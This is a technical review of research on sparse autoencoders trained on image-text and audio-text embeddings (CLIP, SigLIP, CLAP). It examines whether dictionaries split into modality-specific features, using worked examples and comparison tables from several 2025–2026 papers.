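The first case also bears on Lee and colleagues' claim that a nontrivial modality gap implies that some concept has different directions in images and in text. They assume that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. The gap is then a sum of differences between image and text directions, so it can be nonzero only if some of those directions differ. The assumption fails in the first case because $u$ is present only in images. We could restore it by treating $u$ and $v$ as the image and text directions of a single concept that is always present. But that concept would carry no information about the content, and the other 100 concepts would each still have the same direction in both modalities.

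### A split with no gap in the means

The opposite case can occur in two dimensions. Suppose a zebra photo is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1 and its caption is at 30 degrees, while a bus photo is at 180 degrees and its caption is at 210. The two photos average to the center of the circle, and so do the two captions, so the distance between the means is zero.

A dictionary with one feature along each of the four embeddings reconstructs them exactly, using one feature at a time. Every feature is unimodal, with a mean activation of 0.5 in its own modality. In the identity, the two image features cancel each other and so do the two text features. The matching pairs have no active feature in common, even though their cosine is 0.87, much higher than the 0.5 in the first case.

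Two shared features at 15 and 195 degrees would reconstruct the embeddings nearly as well, with a squared error of 0.07. But if the dictionary has room for four features, training for reconstruction favours the split.

| Measurement | First case, 102 features | Second case, 4 features |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 1 | 0 |
| Best linear classifier of modality | 100 percent | 75 percent |
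| Unimodal features | 2 of 102 | 4 of 4 |
| Share of activation in unimodal features | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| Cosine of matching pairs | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Matching pairs that share an active feature | all | none |

The split therefore does not simply reflect the gap, since a large gap can occur with almost no unimodal features, and a complete split can occur with no distance between the means. This affects how some published interventions should be read. For example, when Dhimoïla and colleagues say that unimodal features fully explain the gap, part of their result for the distance between means follows from arithmetic, because balanced features could not have contributed to that distance.

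To find out which case a real dictionary resembles, we need the last row of the table as well as the histogram of modality scores. It would also help to know which features the gap comes from. Projecting each feature's contribution onto the gap gives its share,

$$s_i=\frac{(2M_i-1)(a_i+t_i)\;d_i\cdot\hat\Delta}{\|\hat\Delta\|^2},$$

and the shares add up to 1. In the dictionary of 102 features, $u$ and $v$ have 50 percent each. In the dictionary of 200, every feature has half a percent. A unimodal feature perpendicular to the gap has a share of zero, even if its modality score is 1. Papadimitriou and colleagues do not report these shares, but they released their dictionaries, so anyone can compute them.

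### What a split does imply

After training, an SAE's encoder is a fixed function of the embedding and has no other information about the modality. If image and text embeddings had the same distribution, every feature would have the same mean activation for both, and every modality score would be 0.5. So a unimodal feature shows that the two distributions differ. If it fires for 3 percent of images and never for text, some region of the embedding space contains 3 percent of the images and no texts.

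In a complete split, each embedding has at least one active feature and no feature is active for both modalities, so one can tell images from texts without error by checking which features are active. In the second case, a straight line can classify at most three of the four embeddings correctly, but the active features identify the modality of all four. Unimodal features therefore imply a modality gap in the broad sense of mismatched distributions, but not in the usual sense of a distance between means.

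### Centring each modality before training

The two cases behave differently if we subtract each modality's mean from its embeddings before training the dictionary. In the first case, this removes $u$ and $v$, so each image has exactly the same embedding as its text, and every feature in any dictionary must score 0.5. In the second case, both means are already zero, so centring changes nothing and the split remains. Training a dictionary on centred CLIP embeddings would therefore show how much of the split comes from the constant offset.

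A standard SAE's bias can't do this, because images and texts share it. *TowerBridge* (2026) tested several kinds of centring, including this one, on 24 pretrained checkpoints, and none improved any checkpoint's results on COCO. Centring may still be useful for analysing embeddings.

CLIP embeddings can probably still have many unimodal features after centring. Dhimoïla and colleagues centred CLIP's reconstructed LAION embeddings by modality, which reduced the distance between the image and text means from 0.723 to 0.009. But the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other, went from 0.679 to 0.686. It fell for their other five models, with the largest drop for SigLIP, from 0.940 to 0.669. Two finite samples in hundreds of dimensions never have a distance of zero, even when they come from the same distribution, so some of the remaining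 distance is not due to a mismatch between images and text.

Several teams have trained SAEs on centred embeddings, but not in a way that tests whether joint training splits a dictionary by modality. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) subtracted each modality's mean, then multiplied the embeddings by a constant to make their average length the square root of the number of dimensions. Their Matryoshka SAE applies TopK with several values of $k$ at once and sums the errors, so that a few features give a rough reconstruction and more features refine it. However, they trained each SAE on images alone or on captions alone, so their results cannot show what joint training would do.

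An SAE trained on images left 2.6 percent of the variance in caption embeddings unexplained, and one trained on captions left 1.5 percent of the variance in image embeddings unexplained. These results are not strong evidence for shared directions, because the SAEs were not very sparse in these tests. In the first test, a caption activated about 1,500 of the 6,144 features, and the embedding space has only 768 dimensions. With that many active features, an SAE can reconstruct a caption's embedding even if none of its features means the same thing in both modalities.

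Zaigrajew and colleagues give a more direct example, a feature labelled "smile" from a dictionary trained on images. Its top photos include smiling faces, and its top captions include "portrait of a smiling boy". So a feature learned from centred image embeddings can fire for the right texts. The example is a favourable one, though, because they found the label by comparing the feature's direction with CLIP's text embeddings of single words. Only 140 features in that dictionary passed all their tests for a valid label.

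*MedSAE* (2025) uses the same preprocessing for MedCLIP, a CLIP-style medical model, but again trains the SAE on image embeddings only. Kaushik and colleagues did train jointly with separate biases, and some features still fired for only one modality. They introduced the biases together with a loss that encourages shared features, so their results do not isolate the effect of centring.

Kaushik and colleagues also used one of Zaigrajew and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs, with 32 active features per embedding, to classify ImageNet photos by matching their sparse codes to text codes. Accuracy was 18.5 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for the original CLIP embeddings. We would expect poor transfer if images and text used mostly different features after centring. But they do not say whether they centred the inputs for this test, and without centring the SAE would have received embeddings unlike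 its training data.

Lee and colleagues found that matched image and text features differ in direction, which is the best hint that a split between modalities would survive centring. They trained a separate SAE for each modality, with its own bias that can absorb the modality's mean, so the constant offset alone probably does not explain the difference. If those directions are accurate, a joint dictionary trained on centred embeddings might still learn separate image and text features.

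No published study seems to have trained a joint dictionary on separately centred embeddings and counted its unimodal features. The experiment would take little compute. One could train two SAEs of the same size, with the same number of active features, on the same COCO embeddings, centre each modality separately for only one of them, and compare the modality scores.

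## Attempts to learn shared features, June 2025 to January 2026

The SAEs behind the 2025 counts scored every feature at once, kept the highest scores and learned from reconstruction error alone. If a different encoder or loss yields features that images and text share, without worsening reconstruction, then the embeddings don't force a dictionary to split into image and text features. Three groups tried to learn shared features between June 2025 and January 2026. One replaced the encoder, one made photos and captions use the same features, and one added a loss term that favors sharing.

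### Choosing one feature at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical*, a June 2025 paper by Costa, Fel and colleagues, replaces the encoder with Matching Pursuit, an algorithm from 1993. They built the resulting MP-SAE to find hierarchies of concepts, and image-text embeddings were one of several places where they tried it. The encoder subtracts the usual learned bias from the embedding and then repeats three operations on what is left:

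1. Take the dot product with every feature's direction and choose the feature with the highest result.
2. Record that dot product as the feature's activation.
3. Subtract the activation times the direction.

Five rounds give at most five active features. Each subtraction removes the embedding's entire component along the chosen direction, so the remainder is exactly perpendicular to the feature just used. TopK instead chooses all activations at once, according to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

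The giraffe example from the projection effect shows why this might help. The photo was (0.9, 0, 0.436), the caption was (0, 0.9, 0.436), and a giraffe feature along (0, 0.3, 0.954) fired only for the caption. Suppose the dictionary also has an "image" feature along (1, 0, 0) and a "text" feature along (0, 1, 0), and we run Matching Pursuit for two rounds.

| | Photo | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | "image" at 0.9 | "text" at 0.9 |
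| Remainder | (0, 0, 0.436) | (0, 0, 0.436) |
| Round 2 | giraffe at 0.42 | giraffe at 0.42 |

After the first round, the photo and the caption are identical, so the giraffe feature must activate equally on both. Its modality score rises from 0 to 0.5, although its direction does not change.

The example would turn out differently if the dictionary also had one feature along the whole photo embedding and another along the whole caption embedding. The first round would then choose those and leave no remainder. Matching Pursuit makes a shared dictionary easier to use, but it doesn't rule out a split one.

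### A flatter histogram and an untested explanation

Costa and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK and MP-SAE dictionaries on COCO embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. Each dictionary had 25 times as many features as the embedding has dimensions, with five active per embedding. They plotted the modality scores of Papadimitriou and colleagues. TopK and BatchTopK gave the familiar two-peaked histograms. The MP-SAE histograms were much flatter for all four models, with many features near 0.5. The pattern was the same when they normalized each modality instead of scaling the text by one fifth.

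The published histograms include neither counts nor energy weights. In late rounds, Matching Pursuit fits small remainders, so a feature that fits remainders from unrelated photos and captions could land in the middle of the histogram without having a shared meaning.

To explain this, Costa and colleagues hypothesize that the early rounds take up modality-specific content, leaving shared content for the later ones. They did not test this. One could do so easily by recording the modality score of the feature chosen in each round, or by checking after each round how well a linear classifier tells the image remainders from the text remainders. If the hypothesis is right, the classifier's accuracy should drop toward 50 percent.

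The findings of Dhimoïla and colleagues give some indirect support to the first half of the hypothesis. The near-identical, high-energy unimodal features they found came from MP-SAEs, and Matching Pursuit tends to choose large components first, so the first round probably picks these features. Their measurements give less support to the second half, that what follows is mostly shared.

They used the MP-SAE as the baseline for their Iso-Energy penalty. Using this penalty, they argued in February 2026 that shared features account for the alignment between modalities and unimodal features account for the gap. They tested CLIP and other encoders on a million LAION embeddings, using two measures. One is the ratio of bridge scores between pairs with and without a bimodal feature. The other is the drop in retrieval accuracy, in percentage points, when the unimodal features are removed.

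| | TopK | BatchTopK | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge ratio, 4,096 features, 20 active | 1.98 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Retrieval loss, same dictionaries | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| Bridge ratio, 32,768 features, 50 active | 1.77 | 2.71 | 1.13 |
| Retrieval loss, same dictionaries | 2.4 | 8.9 | 13 |

By both measures, the MP-SAE depends on its unimodal features more than the other two do. Its constant features may explain part of the low bridge ratio, but they can't easily explain the retrieval loss. Removing what all photos share should do little harm to their ranking, so some of the MP-SAE's unimodal features must hold content used in retrieval.

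This does not contradict the flatter histograms, which came from other data, fewer active features and a score based on mean rather than squared activation. An MP-SAE may well have more features in the middle of the range, but those features don't seem to account for most of the matching. It does reconstruct better than the alternatives, with a squared error of 0.14 against 0.22 for TopK and BatchTopK in the smaller dictionaries.

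### One selection for both modalities

A blunter approach is to force a photo and its caption to use the same features. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) trains one set of features for three encoders: CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder and DINO, an image model trained without text. For each captioned photo, it sums each feature's scores across the encoders and keeps the same features, those with the highest sums, for all three. A second loss term trains the photo's code to reconstruct the caption's embedding, and vice versa.

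The test of whether a feature means the same thing in every encoder compared the labels of the 50 test examples that activate it most in each. An overlap of 1 means identical label counts. With the second loss term, the overlap averaged 0.80 under joint selection and 0.26 when each encoder selected its own features. Joint selection made CLIP's reconstructions worse, lowering the explained variance from 0.73 to 0.66 for images and from 0.87 to 0.73 for text.

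Much of that overlap is built in, because the features selected for a photo depend on its caption. Pairing a zebra photo with a caption about buses changes the photo's code. Each encoder also has its own decoder, so a SPARC feature for cats is three directions that share an index in the dictionary. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues needed separate decoders because they wanted to compare models whose embeddings don't share a space. But this design doesn't test whether one direction can serve both images and text, which is the question of interest here.

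### A definition and a theorem

Kaushik and colleagues kept a single encoder and a single decoder. Their paper appeared in January 2026, and the version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the title *Learning multimodal dictionary decompositions with group-sparse autoencoders*. It begins by making "split" precise. Write $\mathrm{supp}(z)$ for the set of active features in a code $z$. A dictionary that can reconstruct every embedding from at most $K$ features is modality-split if

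$$\mathrm{supp}(z_x)\cap\mathrm{supp}(z_y)=\emptyset$$

for every image embedding $x$ and every text embedding $y$, whichever $K$-feature decompositions we choose for them. This is very strict. It covers all images and all texts, matched or not, so one feature that fires for a single photo and a single caption anywhere in the data is enough to break it.

Their theorem concerns $n$ matched pairs whose cosines all exceed some positive number $c$. Suppose a split dictionary of $p$ features reconstructs the embeddings exactly, with non-negative activations and at most $K$ active features each. Then another dictionary, with $p+n$ features and at most $K+1$ active per embedding, also reconstructs them exactly and gives the two codes of every pair a positive dot product.

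The proof constructs that dictionary. The cosine of a pair is a sum over combinations of an image feature and a text feature, so if the cosine is positive, at least one image feature and one text feature must point in similar directions. We can then rewrite the text feature as a part along the image feature plus a perpendicular rest. Take a photo that consists of feature $w_1$ alone and a caption that consists of $w_2$ alone, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Add the feature

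$$w_3=\frac{w_2-0.6\,w_1}{0.8}.$$

The caption is now written as $0.6w_1+0.8w_3$. Its embedding is unchanged, but its code now shares $w_1$ with the photo's, and the dot product of the two codes has gone from 0 to 0.6. Repeating this for every pair completes the proof.

The construction adds one new feature per pair. CC3M, the captioned web images that Kaushik and colleagues trained on, has about three million pairs, while their dictionary for CLIP has 8,192 features. With millions of features, every embedding could have its own direction, as in the structureless dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about. Each added feature also fires for only one text, so the construction improves the alignment of the codes but adds up to three million unimodal features.

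The guaranteed improvement can also be tiny. If 32 features are equally active in both codes, the bound in the proof is $c/1024$, or about 0.0003 for a cosine $c$ of 0.3. The construction works for any two directions less than 90 degrees apart, so it would still work if CLIP stored "zebra" along quite different directions for photos and words.

Kaushik and colleagues take the theorem to suggest that the split comes partly from training on reconstruction alone. The theorem does show that exact reconstruction doesn't require zero overlap, but experiments are needed to determine whether a dictionary of ordinary size can do much better.

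### Making shared features cheaper

Their method adds a group-sparse loss to the reconstruction error. For an image code $z$ and the code $w$ of the matching text, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{gs}(z,w)=\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}.$$

Two features are enough to see how it works.

| | Photo's code | Caption's code | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One shared feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | √2 = 1.41 |

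The total activation is the same in both rows, but the loss is 29 percent lower with sharing. Partial sharing lowers the loss only slightly. The codes from the theorem, (1, 0, 0) for the photo and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for the caption, have a loss of 1.97.

Training minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus $\lambda$ times this loss, with $\lambda=0.05$ for CLIP. Kaushik and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ and chose the largest that kept the average number of active features at 32 or more.

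The encoder also subtracts a different learned bias for each modality, which could explain some of the improvement over a plain SAE. In the earlier zebra example, the photo's embedding is $0.91s+0.41g$ and the words' embedding is $0.91s-0.41g$, where $s$ is the shared concept and $g$ the gap. Features for $s$, $g$ and $-g$ reconstruct both perfectly, with a group-sparse loss of 1.29 + 0.41 + 0.41 = 2.11. Two separate features, one along each embedding, also reconstruct both perfectly, but with a loss of 2. So with one common bias, the loss would favour the split dictionary here. If separate biases subtract $0.41g$ from the photo and $-0.41g$ from the words, the encoder receives $0.91s$ in both cases, and a single shared feature is enough, with a loss of 1.29.

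The last component is a shared random mask, which hides a random 20 percent of the features from TopK at each training step. The same features are hidden for a photo and its caption. Suppose there is one zebra feature for images and another for text. In 16 percent of steps (0.2 × 0.8), the mask hides the image feature but not the text feature, so TopK may select the text feature for the photo, and training then adapts that feature to photos. Masking also gives features that TopK would otherwise never select an occasional chance to be trained.

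### Scoring one feature across two modalities

A feature shared by images and texts is of little use if it fires for zebra photos and for captions about buses. Kaushik and colleagues devised the multimodal monosemanticity score to detect such features. For each feature, they collect the validation images and texts that activate it, then compute the cosine similarity between every image and every text using a different model from the one under study (for CLIP ViT-B/16, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP). The score is the average of these similarities, weighted by the product of the feature's activations on the image and the text.

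Suppose a feature fires at 0.6 for a zebra photo, 0.2 for a horse photo and 0.5 for the caption "a zebra". Multiplying each photo's activation by the caption's gives 0.30 and 0.10, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the cosine between the caption and the photo in the second model is 0.30 for the zebra and 0.20 for the horse, the score is their weighted average, 0.275. The same calculation works within a modality if we leave out the comparison of each input with itself.

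A feature can have a positive score without having a shared meaning. Based on Liang and colleagues' figures, a photo and an unrelated caption have an average cosine of about 0.15 in CLIP, so a feature that fired at random would score about 0.15 if the second model behaved similarly. Kaushik and colleagues therefore plot the scores alongside those of CLIP's raw coordinates as a baseline, giving curves rather than averages. Far more features exceed the baseline with the group-sparse loss than with a plain SAE, and masking raises the number further.

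### The ordinary split is partial

The main experiment used embeddings from CLIP ViT-B/16 and a dictionary of 8,192 features, with 32 active per embedding. To measure how well image codes and text codes agree, Kaushik and colleagues ran zero-shot classification on the codes. They encoded each photo and one text per class, then picked the class whose code had the highest cosine similarity with the photo's code. The numbers are percentages of photos classified correctly.

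| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 65.7 | 41.8 | 30.3 |
| BatchTopK | 65.7 | 27.7 | 17.8 |
| Group-sparse loss | 80.8 | 52.6 | 35.4 |
| Group-sparse loss and mask | 84.2 | 55.4 | 37.3 |
| CLIP embeddings | 91.6 | 68.7 | 68.6 |

In a completely split dictionary, a photo's code has a cosine of zero with every class, so the classifier can only guess and would be right 0.1 percent of the time on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. TopK gets 30.3 percent, and BatchTopK, the type that Papadimitriou and colleagues used, gets 17.8 percent. The dictionaries that people call split therefore have enough features that fire for both modalities to classify many photos correctly. They are far from completely split as the definition requires, so the theorem's starting assumption does not hold for them.

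These scores measure how much the codes overlap, not how much information they carry. A dictionary made up only of bridge pairs would score at chance, but the embeddings reconstructed from it could still allow accurate classification.

The full method closes 71 percent of the gap between TopK and CLIP on CIFAR-10, but only 18 percent on ImageNet. Some of the remaining gap is probably unrelated to modality, because 32 features can't capture everything that distinguishes a thousand classes.

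Kaushik and colleagues also varied the size of the dictionary and the number of active features, using a weaker group-sparse loss and mask. A plain TopK SAE with 2,048 features, 64 of them active, reached 35.7 percent on ImageNet, close to the 37.3 percent that the full method reached in the main experiment. With 8,192 features and 16 active, the plain SAE reached only 27.6 percent. A tight limit on active features seems to make the split worse, as we would expect if an SAE uses fewer features by fusing a concept with its modality. The group-sparse loss and mask helped in all nine settings, and with 4,096 features and 64 active they raised the score from 32.6 to 43.6 percent.

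### Where the extra shared features come from

They also counted how many features fire for images, for text, or for both on 10,000 validation pairs. "Full" is the SAE with the group-sparse loss and the mask.

| | Image only | Text only | Both | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on COCO, plain | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP on COCO, full | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |
| SigLIP2 on CC3M, plain | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
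| SigLIP2 on CC3M, full | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
| AIMv2 on CC3M, plain | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 |
| AIMv2 on CC3M, full | 185 | 216 | 3,910 | 7,977 |

For the main experiment, CLIP on CC3M, they only plot the counts, which change in the same direction.

In the plain CLIP dictionary on COCO, two-thirds of the features fire for both modalities. The rule for counting these features is very lenient, which may explain why the result seems to contradict what Papadimitriou and colleagues found on the same dataset. A feature that fires for a thousand photos and only one caption counts as firing for both, even though its modality score would be close to 1.

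The count of features that fire for both images and text is also a poor guide to alignment. That same dictionary classifies only 18.9 percent of ImageNet photos correctly, while the plain SigLIP2 dictionary, in which fewer than half of the live features fire for both, classifies 45.1 percent correctly.

For SigLIP2, the full method adds 3,766 features to the "both" column, while the number of dead features drops by 3,383 and the number of unimodal features by only 383. For AIMv2, it adds 1,758 shared features, and the number of unimodal features drops by only 62. Training could have repurposed individual features, but overall the method mostly brings dead features into use and leaves about as many unimodal features as before. CLIP on COCO is the exception. It had almost no dead features before, and the increase comes almost entirely from image-only features. "A more multimodal dictionary"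 can therefore mean that shared features have replaced unimodal ones, or that the dictionary has gained shared features while keeping the unimodal ones.

Classification improved for these models too, though less than for CLIP on the easier tasks. On ImageNet, the full method raised accuracy from 45.1 to 48.1 percent with SigLIP2's codes and from 44.3 to 52.2 percent with AIMv2's. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with SigLIP2's codes fell slightly, from 91.8 to 90.6 percent.

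### Music and blonde hair

Kaushik and colleagues believe they were the first to train SAEs on a joint space for sound and text. They used a music-tuned version of CLAP, a model trained like CLIP but on audio clips with descriptions. They trained the SAEs on captioned 30-second clips, and the dictionary again had 8,192 features with 32 active.

| | Genre, percent correct | Instrument, percent correct | Text-to-music retrieval |
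|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 37.6 | 26.5 | 0.023 |
| Group-sparse loss | 70.5 | 30.3 | 0.050 |
| Group-sparse loss and mask | 67.2 | 35.4 | 0.061 |
| CLAP embeddings | 71.0 | 33.9 | 0.075 |

The retrieval score is the average of one divided by the rank of the right clip. The plain SAE loses a lot of accuracy on music too, so poor agreement between codes isn't limited to images. The remedy works much better on music than it did on ImageNet. With the same number of active features as the plain SAE, it brings genre classification almost back to the level of the original embeddings and instrument classification slightly above it.

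They also tried steering, by strengthening a feature labelled "violin" in the code of the prompt "A peaceful song" and then searching for the best-matching clip. The original prompt retrieved a clip without a violin, a small increase retrieved one with a violin in the background, and a larger increase retrieved one with the violin as the main instrument. This kind of use requires a text feature to affect another modality, but they show only one prompt and don't compare the result with a plain SAE.

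For images, they asked what a classifier for blonde hair responds to. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings of celebrity portraits and took the dot product of its weights with each feature's direction. They named each feature after the word or phrase with the closest CLIP embedding. With the full method, the features that counted most toward "blonde" had names such as "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which suggests that the classifier also relies on gender, a known bias in this dataset. The plain SAE's list included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron".

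The name "cactus" may be wrong. Names come from the text encoder, so a feature that points into the image region can get a poor name even if it fires for exactly the right photos. Kaushik and colleagues say that the naming step depends on shared features. Looking at the photos that activate the "cactus" feature would show whether it was misnamed. If they show blonde people, the plain SAE had found a useful feature that could not be named correctly using text.

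### What sharing costs

Kaushik and colleagues do not report how much reconstruction suffers, which we need to know to decide whether the split comes from the embeddings or the method. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues independently confirmed the benefit of the group-sparse loss. For CLIP ViT-L/14, it raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 38.9 to 45.0 percent, but it also raised reconstruction error on COCO from 0.119 to 0.137. Retrieval on COCO got worse for this model, although it improved for some others.

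On its own, the higher error is probably weak evidence that photos and captions store a concept in different directions. Sharing features should not raise the error if images and text use exactly the same directions, and Lee and colleagues later proved that losses of this kind worsen reconstruction when the directions differ. But the group-sparse loss also pulls every activation toward zero, shared or not. At $\lambda=0.05$, with 32 perpendicular features active, this shrinkage alone adds about 0.01 to the squared error if all features are shared and about 0.02 if none are. The measured increase was 0.018, so shrinkage could account for a good part of it unless the experiment used much milder settings.

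## February 2026: shared features carry the alignment, unimodal features carry the gap

Papadimitriou and colleagues concluded that pairs of image and text features connect the two modalities. Dhimoïla and colleagues, who presented their work at ICLR 2026, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, although the two papers share an author, Thomas Fel. They trained a dictionary to favour bimodal features, which images and text share, and argued that these features carry all of the alignment between the two modalities. They also argued that unimodal features produce the modality gap, and that deleting them closes it without harming retrieval. Their tables support only weaker versions of both claims.

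### The Iso-Energy assumption

Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well, so Dhimoïla and colleagues add a second criterion, the Iso-Energy assumption: if images and text truly share a concept, its feature should have the same energy in both. Energy here means the mean *squared* activation, so for feature $k$ the assumption is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}(z_k^2)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}(z_k^2).$$

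A feature that fires at 0.5 for 4 percent of images has an image energy of 0.5² × 0.04 = 0.01. It satisfies the assumption if it also fires at 0.5 for 4 percent of texts, or at 0.25 for 16 percent of them.

Equal energy, like a modality score of 0.5, does not guarantee a shared meaning, since a feature that fires on both zebra photos and bus captions can have it. A feature with a shared meaning can also violate the equal-energy assumption, because captions omit some of what photos show. If 20 percent of photos show grass but only 4 percent of captions mention it, a grass feature that fires equally strongly each time has five times as much energy for images.

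In practice the paper's criterion is much more lenient, counting a feature as bimodal if its score is between 0.05 and 0.95. This allows one modality up to 19 times the energy of the other. The grass feature, with a score of 0.83, would count as bimodal. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the exact cut-offs matter little, because most features score close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

### The penalty and its weight

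To get more features of this kind, they added a term to the training loss of a Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects features one at a time. For a batch of $b$ matching pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{z(x_i)\cdot z(y_i)}{\|z(x_i)\|\,\|z(y_i)\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine between the sparse code of an image and that of its text, and $\beta$ sets its weight in the loss. If the photo activates only feature 1 and the caption only feature 2, the cosine is 0. If both activate only feature 1, the cosine is 1 and the loss is lower by $\beta$. The paper calls an SAE trained with this loss an aligned SAE.

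This penalty is stricter than the Iso-Energy assumption because it depends on which text belongs to which image. The feature for zebra photos and bus captions satisfies Iso-Energy but does not raise the cosine of a matching pair. Unlike the group-sparse loss of January 2026, the new penalty does not pull all activations toward zero, because halving every activation leaves a cosine unchanged.

The penalty raises the similarity of matching codes but never lowers that of mismatched ones, so a feature that fires on every input can reduce the penalty as much as a meaningful one. If such a feature accounts for half of the squared length of every code, any image and any text have codes with a cosine of at least 0.5. Dhimoïla and colleagues saw this when they varied the penalty's weight $\beta$ for CLIP. Below $\beta=10^{-4}$ the penalty had almost no effect, and above $10^{-3}$ the dictionary always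 contained features that fired constantly.

They tried values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$ and kept the largest one that lowered R-squared by less than 0.05, which was about $10^{-4}$. This rule avoids the constant features, but it also pushes features toward being shared as strongly as the R-squared limit allows.

The penalty weight, $\beta=10^{-4}$, may not carry over to other implementations. At this weight, going from completely separate to identical codes lowers the loss by only 0.0001, yet adding the penalty raised CLIP's squared error by 0.022. That trade makes sense if training averages the squared error over CLIP's 512 dimensions, which makes the increase 0.00004. In an implementation that sums the squared errors instead, the same weight would be 512 times weaker relative to reconstruction and might have no effect.

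### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of real embeddings, so the team first tested both SAEs on synthetic data. Each synthetic embedding combined one strong feature specific to its modality with 19 weaker features for its content. The team adjusted the data so that the cosine similarities between images and texts resembled those of CLIP on LAION.

In one dataset, each content feature had nearly the same direction for images and text, with a cosine of 0.999. In the other, that cosine was only 0.1 above the average cosine of a matching pair. After training, the evaluation matched the learned features one-to-one with the true ones and measured how similar their activation patterns were, with 1 being a perfect match.

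| Image and text directions of a concept | Plain SAE | Aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| clearly different | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| practically the same | 0.29 | 0.52 |

When the directions were the same, the plain SAE learned spurious unimodal features, even though its R-squared was at least 0.99. The earlier zebra example, with a shared direction $s$ and a gap direction $g$, showed that this could happen in principle. Here it happened in training, on data whose concepts really were shared. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data almost perfectly and still wrongly split shared concepts into unimodal features.

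The aligned SAE did better, but 0.52 is far from a full recovery and lower than either SAE achieved on the other dataset. The researchers also conclude that the penalty doesn't invent shared features, since it hardly changed the result when the image and text directions differed. But they tested this at only one cosine value, so we don't know whether the penalty would merge the image and text directions for "zebra" if their cosine were 0.8. Merging is most likely in such cases, and they matter most for CLIP.

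The synthetic data also contain strong modality features orthogonal to all the content. Dhimoïla and colleagues later report the same arrangement in real models, so the test shows that their method works if real models do have that arrangement.

### Four measures of a dictionary

Reconstruction error says little about sharing, so they devised four other measures.

Probing accuracy checks whether a feature's direction fits its activations. Like the test from 2025, it uses each direction to tell images from text. A unimodal feature's score is its accuracy at recognizing its own modality. A bimodal feature scores 1 if its direction separates the modalities no better than chance and 0 if it separates them perfectly, so an accuracy of 60 percent gives a score of 0.8. The overall measure is the average of these scores, weighted by each feature's energy.

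The bridge ratio, from the earlier comparison of encoders, compares pairs with at least one bimodal feature to pairs with none. A ratio above 1 is supposed to show that bimodal features account for most of the alignment, but it is easy to reach because a pair needs only one bimodal feature to count. Suppose bimodal features account for 30 percent of the activation in every code and are no better aligned than the rest. The chance that a pair includes no bimodal feature is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the ratio is 0.51 / 0.49, or about 1.04. At 50 percent, it would be 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

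Functional and distributional agreement (FDA) corrects for how much energy the bimodal features have. It matches the distribution of image energy over the dictionary's directions to the distribution of text energy, favoring matches between similar directions. It then takes the ratio of the similarity that involves bimodal features to the similarity that doesn't, and divides it by the same ratio for energy. If bimodal features hold half of the energy but 80 percent of the similarity, the FDA is (0.8/0.2)/(0.5/0.5) = 4. Values above 1 are to be expected, because the energy of a feature active in both modalities can mostly be matched to the same feature, while the energy of an image-only feature must always be matched to other features.

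Recall loss is the drop in recall when the unimodal features are removed, and it is the only one of the four measures that involves an intervention. Recall here is the share of images and texts whose own partner ranks first among 256 candidates.

### Six models

The team trained a plain and an aligned SAE for each of six models, using a million LAION pairs, eight features per embedding dimension and 20 active features. CLIP and OpenCLIP each appear in two sizes, and "L" marks the larger one. Each cell gives the plain SAE's result first.

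| Model | Squared error | Probing accuracy | Bridge ratio | FDA | Recall loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.141, 0.163 | 0.847, 0.915 | 0.327, 4.232 | 2.6, 4.6 | 22.4, 12.5 |
| CLIP-L | 0.207, 0.213 | 0.843, 0.868 | 1.566, 4.086 | 3.9, 4.8 | 3.9, 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.246, 0.257 | 0.849, 0.880 | 4.072, 16.02 | 4.4, 8.2 | 3.7, 1.8 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.244, 0.253 | 0.845, 0.873 | 8.737, 16.58 | 9.8, 16.5 | 0.1, 0.0 |
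| SigLIP | 0.212, 0.214 | 0.897, 0.899 | 1.370, 2.182 | 8.8, 35.0 | 2.3, 0.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.115, 0.115 | 0.886, 0.903 | 0.713, 1.475 | 8.2, 18.2 | 0.7, −0.6 |

The aligned SAE does better on all four measures for all six models. But the paper overstates the result when it reports that the bridge ratio rises by more than an order of magnitude across models. The ratio rises about thirteenfold for CLIP, but only by a factor of between 1.6 and 4 for the other five. It also exceeds 1 without any penalty in four of the six models, so the plain dictionaries for those four already derived most of their alignment from pairs with a bimodal feature.

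When the ratios are converted to shares, the share of CLIP's bridge score that involves a bimodal feature rises from 25 to 81 percent. For SigLIP2 it rises from 42 to 60 percent, so pairs of unimodal features still account for 40 percent, even after training against them. The paper's statement that bimodal features drive the alignment "almost entirely" fits the two OpenCLIP models, at 94 percent, but not SigLIP2. Some of the remainder may come from an image offset paired with a text offset, which adds to the bridge score without helping to find the right caption.

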